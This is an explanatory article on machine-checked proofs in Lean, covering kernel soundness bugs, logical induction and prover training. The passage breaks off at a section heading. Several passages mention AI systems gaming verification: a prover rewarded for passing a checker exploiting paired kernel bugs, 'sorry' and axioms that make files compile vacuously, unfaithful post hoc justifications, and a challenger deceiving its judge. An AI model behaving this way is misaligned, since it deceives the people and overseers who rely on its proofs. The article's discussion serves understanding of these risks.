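# Can neural networks build formal belief systems and justify them with machine-checked proofs?

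## Formal proofs, proof checkers and what a formal belief system is

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Mathematicians and software engineers write formal proofs with programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, and neural networks have learned to write them too. When a person asks a network a question, it normally gives an answer and a prose explanation, which the person has to read and judge. The person can instead ask for an answer with a formal proof, which a small program checks in the same way no matter who or what wrote it.

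People wanted computers to check proofs before neural networks were writing them. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it after years of review. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer certify it. According to the logician Avigad, Hales's Flyspeck project eventually checked both the pen-and-paper parts and the calculations, down to the construction of the integers and the real numbers.

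### One theorem, from the text to the kernel

Most AI systems that write formal proofs write them in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Here is a complete Lean theorem:

```lean
theorem slippery_road (rain wet slippery : Prop)
    (h1 : rain → wet) (h2 : wet → slippery) (h3 : rain) : slippery := by
  apply h2
  apply h1
  exact h3
```

Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement, a claim written in Lean's formal language. `Prop` is Lean's word for propositions, so `rain`, `wet` and `slippery` can stand for any three claims. The labels `h1` (rain makes the road wet), `h2` (a wet road is slippery) and `h3` (it is raining) name the premises, which the proof uses without proving. The conclusion comes after the statement's last colon.

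The remaining three lines are tactics, commands that change what is left to prove. The goal is initially `slippery`. `apply h2` uses the second premise backwards and changes the goal to `wet`. `apply h1` then changes it to `rain`, and `exact h3` completes the proof because `h3` is exactly that claim.

The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof, never sees these commands. Lean runs them and builds a proof term, which for this theorem is

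```lean
fun rain wet slippery h1 h2 h3 => h2 (h1 h3)
```

This looks like a program because, under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proposition is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type. The premise `h1` is then a function that takes a proof of `rain` and returns a proof of `wet`. An inference rule specifies how to derive a new judgement from those already established. The rule used here is function application: if *f* has type *A → B* and *a* has type *A*, then *f a* has type *B*. Logicians call this modus ponens. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the core of Lean's logic using six kinds of expression and thirteen inference rules, excluding the machinery for defining new data types.

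The kernel receives a name, a statement and a term. It works out the term's type from the inside out. Since `h3` has type `rain`, `h1 h3` has type `wet`, and so `h2 (h1 h3)` has type `slippery`. The kernel then compares this type with the statement, and if they agree, it stores the theorem under its name so that later proofs can cite it. If the proof term had been `h1 (h2 h3)`, the kernel would have rejected it, because `h2` requires a proof of `wet` and `h3` is a proof of `rain`. The type and the statement also agree if they match after computation. For example, the kernel treats `7 * 13` and `91` as the same number, because the first evaluates to the second.

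The kernel certifies that the conclusion follows from the premises. It does not check whether it is raining, so a person can accept the proof and still doubt that it is.

### Why an untrusted author can write the proof

The kernel checks only the proof term, so it doesn't matter how the term was produced. This idea goes back to Robin Milner's LCF system. Paulson's *Computational Logic* (2017) explains that in the LCF approach, users can add their own code for constructing proofs without risking correctness, because the trusted core still has to check the code's output. Lean's newer automation follows the same principle. According to a June 2026 talk by the Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, the tactic `grind` uses methods from industrial solvers and runs several cooperating search engines, but it outputs an ordinary proof term. Avigad gives an example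 from mathematics in which researchers applied a heuristic search to the Pythagorean triples problem, and in the negative case the search produced a formal proof that could certify the result.

A neural network can play the same role. It can guess, imitate or try things at random. If a guess is bad, the checker rejects it and some computing time is wasted.

This arrangement is useful because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. At each point in a proof, the author must choose what to do next, and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, offers more than 270,000 theorems to choose from. Citing two theorems in a row gives over 70 billion possibilities, before the author has decided which objects to apply them to. The checker only has to follow the steps of one finished proof. More than 750 people contributed to Mathlib over years, but the official kernel checks the library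 in 33.7 minutes of processor time, and the fastest rival in a public comparison needs 63 seconds. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the Lean FRO gave its verdict on Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after he announced it in November 2026, although the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any human to read through.

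That holds for the proofs people actually write, but it is not guaranteed. Deciding whether two Lean expressions are equal can take an amount of computation that Carneiro calls "galactically large" in the worst case, and on some contrived expressions the procedure would never stop. Kernels therefore end a check when it exceeds a set limit. This is safe in that the kernel accepts nothing, but a true theorem can fail the check if its proof is awkward.

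### How much trust a kernel deserves

A kernel can be wrong because its logic is inconsistent or because its code has a mistake. The logic is fairly trustworthy. Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with some additional large infinite sets is consistent, although Lean 4 has since added features that the argument does not directly cover. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out an unconditional proof of consistency inside Lean itself.

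Nobody reported a soundness bug, meaning a flaw that lets the kernel accept a false theorem, in the kernel code during Lean 3's release history. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel, largely to make it faster, and the extensions introduced some soundness bugs.

Carneiro's response was Lean4Lean, a second complete kernel for Lean 4, written in Lean itself. In his tests it could check all of Mathlib and ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel, which is written in C++. Because Lean can also be used to prove things about programs, he could then start to prove that the kernel works correctly. He found a bug when he failed to prove one of the theorems and worked backwards to an exploit. To save time, the kernel stores with every expression a short number that records whether the expression still contains loose variables. If the expression is nested deeply enough, this number overflows.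 The code detected the overflow and printed an error, but then continued with the default value of zero, which means that there are no loose variables. From that wrong value Carneiro could derive that two different levels of Lean's hierarchy of types are equal, although the logic depends on keeping them distinct. Testing would be very unlikely to have found the bug, because nobody writes expressions nested that deeply.

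So far, the verification covers the main body of the type checker but not inductive types (Lean's mechanism for defining data such as numbers and lists) or the step that adds a new theorem to the store. Carneiro also reports an error in his earlier pen-and-paper work on Lean's logic that turned two of its theorems back into conjectures. He still believes both are true, and the soundness argument does not depend on them.

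The next serious trouble came from inductive types. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check certain arguments in the definition of an inductive type. The old nanoda checked those arguments but failed to check the type name in one kind of expression. The proof placed that kind of expression in the arguments that the official kernel left unchecked. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after his report. Lean4Lean had the official kernel's bug too, because Carneiro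 had ported that part of the code.

Less than a week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug was milder because, according to the Lean (2026) release notes, exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to cheat. The Collatz bug got past the separate checking procedure that the developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs, according to the Lean (2026) notes on the repair. Soundness bugs have also turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Paulson noted in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. A flaw outside the kernel, in Lean's string handling, made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show up as checked, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

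The main remedy for kernel bugs is more kernels. When two kernels give different verdicts on the same file, at least one has a bug, and the file helps its author find it. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs competing checkers on the same files and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, including variants, in languages from Rust and Haskell to COBOL and TeX. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite, while several entries near the bottom of the ranking accepted at least one.

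De Moura concludes from the Collatz affair that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. That seems right for honest authors. Two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, which is the usual argument for cross-checking, and a mathematician who formalizes a proof in good faith will almost never stumble on two bugs that let the same false proof through both kernels. But a network rewarded for passing the checker may find such a pair if its search can test output against both kernels. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. For proofs from a strong AI system, then, acceptance by several current kernels that share little code is very good evidence of validity, and much stronger evidence than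 acceptance by one kernel running in the same process as the system's own code.

### Files that compile without proving their claim

Exploits of this kind are rare and take skill. There are much plainer ways to produce a Lean file that compiles and proves nothing.

In Lean, the word `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, so that people can sketch a long proof and fill in the parts later. A file with `theorem riemann : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry` compiles with a warning, because `sorry` uses a special axiom that yields a proof of anything.

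An author can also add axioms openly. An axiom is a named premise that the system accepts permanently, so every later proof can use it. Lean's standard library has a few, including one that makes two propositions equal whenever each implies the other, and anyone may declare more. The kernel stores a theorem only after checking that its proof term has the type given in the statement. An axiom has no proof term, so the kernel checks only that the statement is well formed. It therefore accepts the line `axiom shortcut : False`, and since every statement follows from a contradiction, every later theorem in the file can be proved from that axiom.

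Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For `slippery_road`, the list is empty. If a proof depends on a `sorry`, even one in another file, the list includes the special axiom. Proofs that have the kernel run compiled code and accept the result without checking it also need scrutiny. Carneiro describes this feature as "unsound by design" because a user can make the compiled code differ from the definition it is meant to implement. Mathlib avoids the feature completely.

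The axiom list does not include premises in the theorem's statement, such as `h1`, `h2` and `h3`, so someone has to read the statement to find them. For example, every kernel accepts a theorem that takes the Riemann hypothesis as a premise and returns it as the conclusion. The theorem's axiom list contains only the standard axioms that Mathlib's definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function bring in. A reader can catch the problem by comparing the statement with the intended one, and some tools help with this.

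### What a formal belief system is

Mathlib is a large body of claims, each with a proof from a few axioms. Most of what people believe has no such proof. For example, a person can be fairly sure that it will rain tomorrow without being able to prove it.

A formal belief system, as used here, has a formal language, a set of accepted premises, and a set of conclusions. Each conclusion has either a proof or a credence, which is the probability the system assigns to it. The premises include the axioms of the logic and any assumed facts about the world. Mathlib is the special case with no credences and no assumed facts about the world. A neural network that kept such a system would have to write its claims in the formal language, make its premises explicit, and attach to each conclusion either a credence or a proof that a kernel accepts.

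Given credences in the premises, a valid proof sets a minimum credence for the conclusion. Suppose the system gives each of the three premises of `slippery_road` a credence of 0.9. Because the proof is valid, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. Coherent probabilities therefore require a credence of at least 0.7 in a slippery road. With ten such premises, the sum reaches 1 and the minimum falls to 0. A long valid argument from fairly likely premises can thus leave its conclusion almost unsupported, which matters much more for claims about the everyday world than for arithmetic.

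### Validity, fidelity and faithfulness

Suppose someone asks a network whether 91 is prime. From its training data, the network has learned only that two-digit numbers beginning with 9 are nearly always composite (of the ten from 90 to 99, only 97 is prime), so it answers that 91 is not prime. When asked for a proof, it gives 7 × 13 = 91.

The kernel checks whether the proof is valid, meaning that it establishes the formal statement. This proof is valid, and the kernel accepts it after multiplying 7 by 13 and getting 91.

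Fidelity is whether the formal statement means what the person asked. A good formal version of "91 is not prime" would be that there are two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 91. If the network leaves out "both greater than 1", 7 and 13 still prove the statement and the kernel still accepts the proof. But the statement no longer means that 91 is not prime, because the same statement also holds for 97, which is prime, since 1 × 97 = 97. No kernel can catch this error, because a kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, not against the English question.

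A justification is faithful if it reflects what caused the network to give its answer. The factorization in this story is not faithful. It is a post hoc proof, which the network found after the first digit had already determined its answer.

The proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether 91 is composite, even if the network reached its answer another way. The network's actual reason matters once that person draws conclusions about the network. Someone who assumed the factorization was the network's reason would expect it to do well on other numbers, and would get a wrong answer about 97. Requiring proofs with a good formal statement would prevent that particular error, because 97 is prime and has no such factorization, but it would not show how the network had been reaching its answers.

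There are other ways to have some of the three properties without the rest. A network that tried dividing by 7 but mistakenly wrote 7 × 12 = 91 would be giving its true reason in an invalid proof. A network that divided correctly but left "both greater than 1" out of the statement would be giving its true reason in a valid proof, but of a different statement from the one it was asked to prove.

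## Theory: how a network could hold beliefs it cannot prove

The network asked about 91 could have found a short proof. For many other questions there is no proof, or the shortest one is too long to find. A system that believed only what it could prove would have no view on these questions, however good the evidence. For example, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. His theorem does not prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in *Logical Induction* that it tempted them to raise their credence in the conjecture. A formal belief system needs credences for claims like this one, and rules that keep those credences consistent with each other.

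### What proofs leave out

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, and Barkley Rosser in a sharper form in 1936, that a consistent theory leaves some statements undecided if it contains basic arithmetic and a computer program can list its axioms. "Undecided" means the theory proves neither the statement nor its negation. Lean's logic meets both conditions, so if it is consistent, it leaves some statements undecided.

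Statements and proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so a sentence about numbers can also be about proofs. Gödel used this to construct, for a theory T, a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in T". If T proved G, a program could check the proof, and since T can reproduce any finished computation step by step, T would also prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. Adding G to the axioms gives a new theory with another undecided sentence. Rosser changed Gödel's sentence so that consistency alone also rules out a proof of its negation.

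Some undecided statements are ones that mathematicians had wanted to settle for other reasons. Standard set theory, for example, does not decide the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets.

Long proofs are a more common obstacle. No program can calculate, for every provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, another program could decide whether any given statement is provable by trying every text up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this. As a result, some fairly short theorems have enormously long shortest proofs. Even a routine calculation can take too long. For example, someone without time to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π can only guess it.

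### Why ordinary probability asks too much

Without rules, a network could give a credence of 0.9 to a claim and also to its negation. Probability theory forbids this, but it also requires a reasoner to be certain of every theorem. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because a true claim follows from anything. The reasoner would then have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. The same argument applies to every theorem.

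Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues report that it was recognized at least as early as 1950, by the statistician I. J. Good. It also affects the usual argument for obeying the laws of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A bookmaker can construct such bets by knowing just one logical fact that the other person does not, so every reasoner with limited computing power is vulnerable to them. A network therefore needs weaker rules, or a way of getting closer to the full ones over time.

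### Christiano's predictor and challenger

In Arbital's *Learning and logic*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers how to train a network on statements whose truth nobody can check. The network can be trained to predict the truth values of sentences that are easy enough to check, but people would have to hope that its skill carried over to harder ones, with no way to tell whether it had. Christiano is sceptical that it would, and suggests training the network on consistency as well. A person or a program can check whether two credences are consistent without knowing whether either sentence is true.

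His scheme has a predictor P, which assigns a probability to any sentence, and a challenger A, which earns a reward for exposing inconsistencies in P's answers. There is also a growing list of observations, which are sentences already known to be true. The sentences can contain variables, and a sentence with a variable is a claim about every value, so "x + 0 = x" means that this holds for all x. A can make four kinds of challenge:

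1. For any two sentences φ and ψ, P(φ) should equal P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The chance that the road is wet is the chance that it is wet and it is raining, plus the chance that it is wet and it is not raining.
2. For any sentence φ with a variable x, and any term t that can replace x, P(φ ∧ φ[x := t]) should equal P(φ). A general claim already covers its instances, so adding "and 7 + 0 = 7" to "x + 0 = x" should not change the probability.
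3. If φ and ψ are obviously equivalent, P(φ) should equal P(ψ). Christiano does not define "obviously", but φ∧ψ and ψ∧φ would be a clear case.
4. For any observation φ, P(φ) should be 1.

The fourth rule ties P to the facts and fixes the scale. A predictor that gave every sentence a probability of 0 would satisfy the first three rules.

In each round, A picks a challenge, and separate copies of P assign a probability to each sentence in it, so that P cannot adjust one answer to fit another. If the answers break the rule, P receives a penalty and A receives a reward. Christiano suggests using the total KL divergence from P's answers to the closest consistent set of answers as the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match.

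Let φ be "the road is wet" and ψ "it is raining", and suppose that P(φ) = 0.7, P(φ∧ψ) = 0.5 and P(φ∧¬ψ) = 0.3. The last two add up to 0.8, so P violates the first rule by 0.1. If each answer counts as a separate yes-or-no forecast, the closest consistent answers are about 0.73, 0.46 and 0.27, and the penalty is about 0.008. For small violations the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap to 0.2 would make it roughly four times as large. Training then nudges P towards answers that add up. The penalty does not depend on whether the road is wet, and it would also be zero for the answers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

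In this scheme, a proof serves as a list of questions for A to ask. Suppose P gives 0.9 to "it is raining", 0.9 to "if it is raining, the road is wet", and only 0.5 to "the road is wet". These credences are inconsistent, because the two premises set a minimum of 0.8 for the conclusion, as in the `slippery_road` example, but no single rule covers all three. If A also asks about the sentences in between, such as "it is raining and the road is wet", P has to break a rule whatever it answers. A short proof therefore gives A a short list of questions that pushes P's credence in the conclusion up to the minimum that the premises allow. Christiano makes a similar point about computations, where A can force P to be right about the result by going through the steps one at a time.

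### What full consistency would mean, and two problems

Christiano states that if P never violated the four rules, its probabilities would correspond to a distribution over models consistent with the observations. A model here is a complete possible world, in which every sentence is either true or false. The probability of a sentence would be the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Every logical consequence of the observations would then have probability 1, including theorems that nobody has proved.

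He adds that P will never pass every possible challenge, because that would contradict Gödel's theorem. Suppose some program P did, and the observations included a short list of axioms for arithmetic. A second program could then build a theory by going through all sentences in order. For each one, it would use P to compute the probability of everything accepted so far together with the sentence, and then together with the sentence's negation, and accept whichever gave the higher probability. By the first rule, the two numbers add up to the probability of what the program had accepted before, so the higher one is never zero. The result would be a consistent theory of arithmetic that decides every sentence and that a program can list, which Gödel and Rosser proved impossible. A network is a program too, so A can always find another mistake, however long the training lasts.

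Relevance is the first of two problems that Christiano himself raises. If training can fix only some of P's inconsistencies, P will be consistent only on the kinds of questions A tends to ask. A's reward does not depend on whether anyone cares about those questions, so A could spend all its time on long, pointless formulas. Christiano considers several repairs for the case where people care about one sentence φ. A's reward could be the size of P's error on a sentence multiplied by how informative that sentence is to P about φ. A third learner could estimate each sentence's relevance to φ. Or A could get a larger reward for errors on simple sentences. He finds no principled reason to think any of these would work, and he writes that the whole scheme is useless without a solution.

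The other problem is that A can penalize P only for breaking one of the four rules, but people also reason from statistical regularities, analogies and axioms they have come to trust. Christiano tests this with mathematical induction, which is not among the rules. Suppose P is confident that φ holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for n it holds for n + 1, but gives a low probability to φ(1,000,000). A can ask about 500,000, then about the middle of whichever half contains the drop in P's credence. After about twenty questions, A finds two consecutive numbers between which P's credence drops, although P accepts the rule that links them. This drop may be much smaller than the original gap, but a better choice of questions can limit how much it shrinks.

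Christiano thinks induction is a lucky case. P might be able to tell that some other axiom is true and still lose nothing by giving it a low probability, because A has no quick way to turn the error into a violation. To address this, people could judge whether P's beliefs are inconsistent, or a judge could be trained on their verdicts. But then A would gain by deceiving the judge, and the judge would have to weigh partial inconsistencies against each other, which pure logic never requires. The second problem is probably worse for claims about the everyday world, because most of the evidence for them is statistical and the four rules give no way to decide how much it should count.

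Christiano described the scheme as extremely preliminary and did not report training it. The experiments on consistency in a later section concern ordinary facts.

### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also started from inconsistencies that an opponent can exploit, but they wanted a precise standard and a proof that some program meets it. They treat each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's credence on a given day is the price at which it must both buy and sell that share. A deductive process slowly outputs theorems. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.

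Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 and then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, but they are worth at least $10 because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

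A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. We calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of truth values consistent with what the deductive process has published so far. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a "logical inductor", if no polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices. Polynomial time means that the computing time for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The criterion is weaker than the consistency requirement of ordinary probability, because it allows a reasoner to have inconsistent credences as long as no polynomial-time trader can exploit them.

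Many guarantees follow from this condition, usually because a violation would give some trader a profitable strategy. The price of every sentence converges, since a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high without end. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the theory refutes. The limiting price of an undecided sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. If it fell towards 0, a trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on shares when the price dropped below a half, 25 cents more when it dropped below a quarter, and so on. The trader would never spend more than its dollar, and the possible value of its shares would grow without limit because the theory never refutes the sentence.

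These limiting prices are fully consistent, which Christiano's P can never be. However, no program can output them, only prices that approach them.

Reaching the right answer in the limit is not very impressive by itself, because a program could do it by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof turned up. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, emphasizes that a logical inductor outpaces its deductive process. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and take longer and longer to run. For each input n, running the program proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but the run may take centuries. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern and gives the nth statement a credence near 1 by day n, long before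 the run could finish. The paper compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor also learns to give a credence of about 10 per cent to the claim that the nth digit is a 7.

The paper also contains a program that satisfies the criterion. Each day, the program combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, using a budget to limit each one's losses. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain never exceeds a dollar. Such prices exist because the traders' orders have to change smoothly with the price, so if a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

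Nobody could run this algorithm usefully, because it searches for prices by brute force and its traders eventually include every fast trading program. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. Its guarantees also concern only the long run, so a logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if someone set all its credences to 0 on day 23. No program can calculate in advance the day by which the credence in a theorem will be high. If one could, it could wait until that day and use the price to decide whether any given sentence was provable, and no program can do that for every sentence. The algorithm also has no way of choosing which questions to devote computation to, which is close to the relevance problem in Christiano's scheme.

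The criterion is still a useful description of the goal when training a real network. The inconsistencies that matter are those an efficient opponent can find and profit from. Christiano's A is a single trained opponent of this kind, but a network that beats one opponent may still lose to another, so the theorems about logical inductors do not carry over to it.

### Credences spread over possible worlds

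Christiano's P can store its beliefs in whatever form training produces. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) instead represents beliefs as weights on kinds of world. It builds on work by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who showed how to list every kind of world that a first-order language can describe up to a given level of detail. First-order logic is the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", and the level of detail is how deeply these quantifiers are nested. The credence in a statement is the total weight of the listed kinds of world in which it is true.

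Huang's small example has one relation, "less than", and two nested quantifiers. An individual either is or is not less than itself, which gives 2 cases. A second individual can relate to the first in 8 ways, because three facts can each be true or false: whether the first is less than the second, whether the second is less than the first, and whether the second is less than itself. A full description of the first individual also states which of these 8 kinds of second individual exist, which can be done in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Multiplying by the 2 cases gives 512 kinds of individual. A possible world is a choice of which kinds exist, so there are 2⁵¹² worlds, a number with 155 digits.

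Many of these worlds are contradictory, but the contradiction may show only at a greater level of detail. The system gives such a world some weight until a check exposes the contradiction, then shares that weight among the nearest surviving worlds in proportion to the weight they already have. If three worlds have a weight of one third each and one turns out to be contradictory, the other two rise to one half. If the system starts by giving some weight to every world it cannot yet refute, and repeats this process at every level of detail, its beliefs converge to those of a logically omniscient reasoner. No program can compute that limit, because no program can decide in general which worlds are consistent.

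Before the limit, two logically equivalent statements can have different credences. For example, two different worlds may both be contradictory even though the system has not yet detected either contradiction. "The first world is real" is then equivalent to "both worlds are real", since both statements are false in every consistent world. But the system gives some weight to the first statement and none to the second, because it has already detected that the two worlds exclude each other. Huang allows this deliberately, because a system that had to give all equivalent statements the same credence would need a prover to identify them, and the beliefs are meant to help build the prover. Christiano's third rule avoids the same circularity by covering only obvious equivalences.

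The way Huang's system stores its beliefs ensures from the start that the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that "φ and ψ" is never more probable than φ. Christiano's P has to learn such relations from penalties. Storing beliefs this way takes a lot of space, because the number of worlds grows faster than exponentially with each additional quantifier. Huang suggests treating some possibilities as indistinguishable, which saves space but means that the prover may miss some theorems. The paper also describes a two-player game about which possibilities are consistent. A network could in principle learn from it by playing against itself, as networks have learned chess and Go. Huang did not implement it and presents the whole proposal as theoretical.

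### Can a system vouch for its own proofs?

A network that keeps a store of proved theorems would benefit from also believing that whatever its kernel accepts is true. If it could prove this, it could rely on results proved by another copy of itself without looking at the proofs, or replace its kernel with a faster one that accepts the same statements. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and a related theorem by Martin Löb show that it cannot prove this in its own logic.

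The second theorem states that a consistent theory T of the kind described above cannot prove its own consistency. As shown above, if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. That argument is elementary enough to carry out in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G has no proof". Since G amounts to "G has no proof", if T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

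Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to any single statement φ: if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. To see why, suppose that T proves this conditional, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if T does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

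So a system can prove that its proofs of φ are trustworthy only if it can also prove φ. A system that already has a proof of φ loses nothing, because it can use φ directly. The restriction matters for a general policy of trusting its own proofs, which has to cover statements whose proofs the system has not seen and statements that have no proof.

The same restriction applies to proofs about checkers. A full soundness proof must show that the program accepts only what the rules of the logic allow, and that the rules never lead to a falsehood. The first is an ordinary fact about a program, and the logic can often prove it. The second implies that the logic is consistent, so its proof has to assume something that the logic itself cannot prove. For Lean, Carneiro's argument assumes the consistency of set theory with some additional large infinite sets. Proving that assumption would require a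 further one. The soundness proofs for checkers among the 2026 cases below also need such assumptions.

This limit matters little in practice. The kernel bugs described earlier were failures of the first kind, where a program did not follow its rules, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out proving that a program follows them. A proof in T that T is consistent would also be poor evidence, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. People trust arithmetic mostly because they understand what the axioms mean and because a great deal of use has produced no contradiction.

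A system with credences can use the second of those reasons. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor working from Peano arithmetic comes to believe that the axioms lead to no contradiction within any length that a program can calculate, however fast the length grows from day to day. Its credence that they never lead to a contradiction stays strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for every undecided statement. "Logical Induction" acknowledges that the first result is easy to get, because a program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would have the same property. Distrusting inconsistent theories in time is harder. If a fast program lists a sequence of such theories, a logical inductor learns to disbelieve the nth by day n, even when the shortest contradiction is far too long to find.

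A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later credences. Roughly, conditional on its later credence in φ being above 0.95, its present credence in φ is at least about 0.95. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of general self-trust for proofs, but it is possible here because the trust is approximate. For example, a sentence can amount to "on day n, the credence in this sentence will be below 0.8". A credence clearly below 0.8 would make the sentence true, and one clearly above would make it false, so traders could profit either way. The credence therefore settles so close to 0.8 that no fast trader can predict which side it will fall on.

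## Training experiments: finding a proof of a given statement

Nobody can run a logical inductor in practice, but researchers have trained networks to reach the other kind of conclusion in a formal belief system, one with a proof. In these experiments, a person or program supplies the formal statement, and a network called the prover has to find a proof that the kernel accepts.

This task is unusually convenient for machine learning because the kernel can check millions of attempts without a human reader. But the kernel reports only whether a proof is valid, so a weak prover that attempts hard theorems fails every time and has nothing to learn from.

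### The training loop

Provers usually start as language models, which are networks trained to continue a text, and then learn from human-written proofs. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover built from scratch, with all of its parts published, so its training is easy to follow. The network was trained first on 10 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text about mathematics and code, and then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Each step consists of a proof state (the current goal and the available premises), the tactic the human author used, and the number of steps left in the proof. The first step of `slippery_road` would be the goal `slippery` with the premises `h1`, `h2` and `h3`, the tactic `apply h2`, and the number 3.

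From then on, the prover produces its own training data:

1. The system picks a statement from a large collection that comes without proofs.
2. The prover proposes tactics one at a time, or writes a whole proof.
3. Lean runs the proposal, and the kernel accepts or rejects the finished proof.
4. The system stores the accepted proofs and trains the network on them.
5. The improved network goes back to the collection, where it can now prove some statements that were too hard before.

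Researchers call this expert iteration. The "expert" is the network combined with a search that tries many tactics and finds proofs the network would rarely write on its first attempt. The network learns to imitate those proofs, and the next search uses the improved network.

OpenAI's GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever described in 2020, was an early prover based on a language model. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) credits GPT-f and PACT (2021) with establishing language models as a source of tactics. In 2022 OpenAI used expert iteration to train a prover for Lean on high-school competition problems, and explained why the methods that worked for chess and Go do not carry over directly to theorem proving.

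One obstacle is that a Go player chooses from a finite list of moves, while a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. For example, one problem asks for a proof that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n! is a perfect square, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The prover's language model had to generate n + 1 itself rather than select it from a list. It produced the tactic `use n + 1`, meaning that the fraction is the square of n + 1, and a standard algebra tactic confirmed it.

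The other obstacle is that a prover has no opponent. A program that learns Go by playing against itself always faces a player of its own strength, but a theorem's difficulty does not adjust to the prover. OpenAI instead used a set of statements of graded difficulty, collected by hand and without proofs. The hardest resembled those in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition and undergraduate problems. At first the prover could prove only a few of the collected statements. After eight rounds of searching and retraining, it solved 41.2 per cent of miniF2F, compared with 29.3 per cent for the best earlier result.

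### Learning from failures

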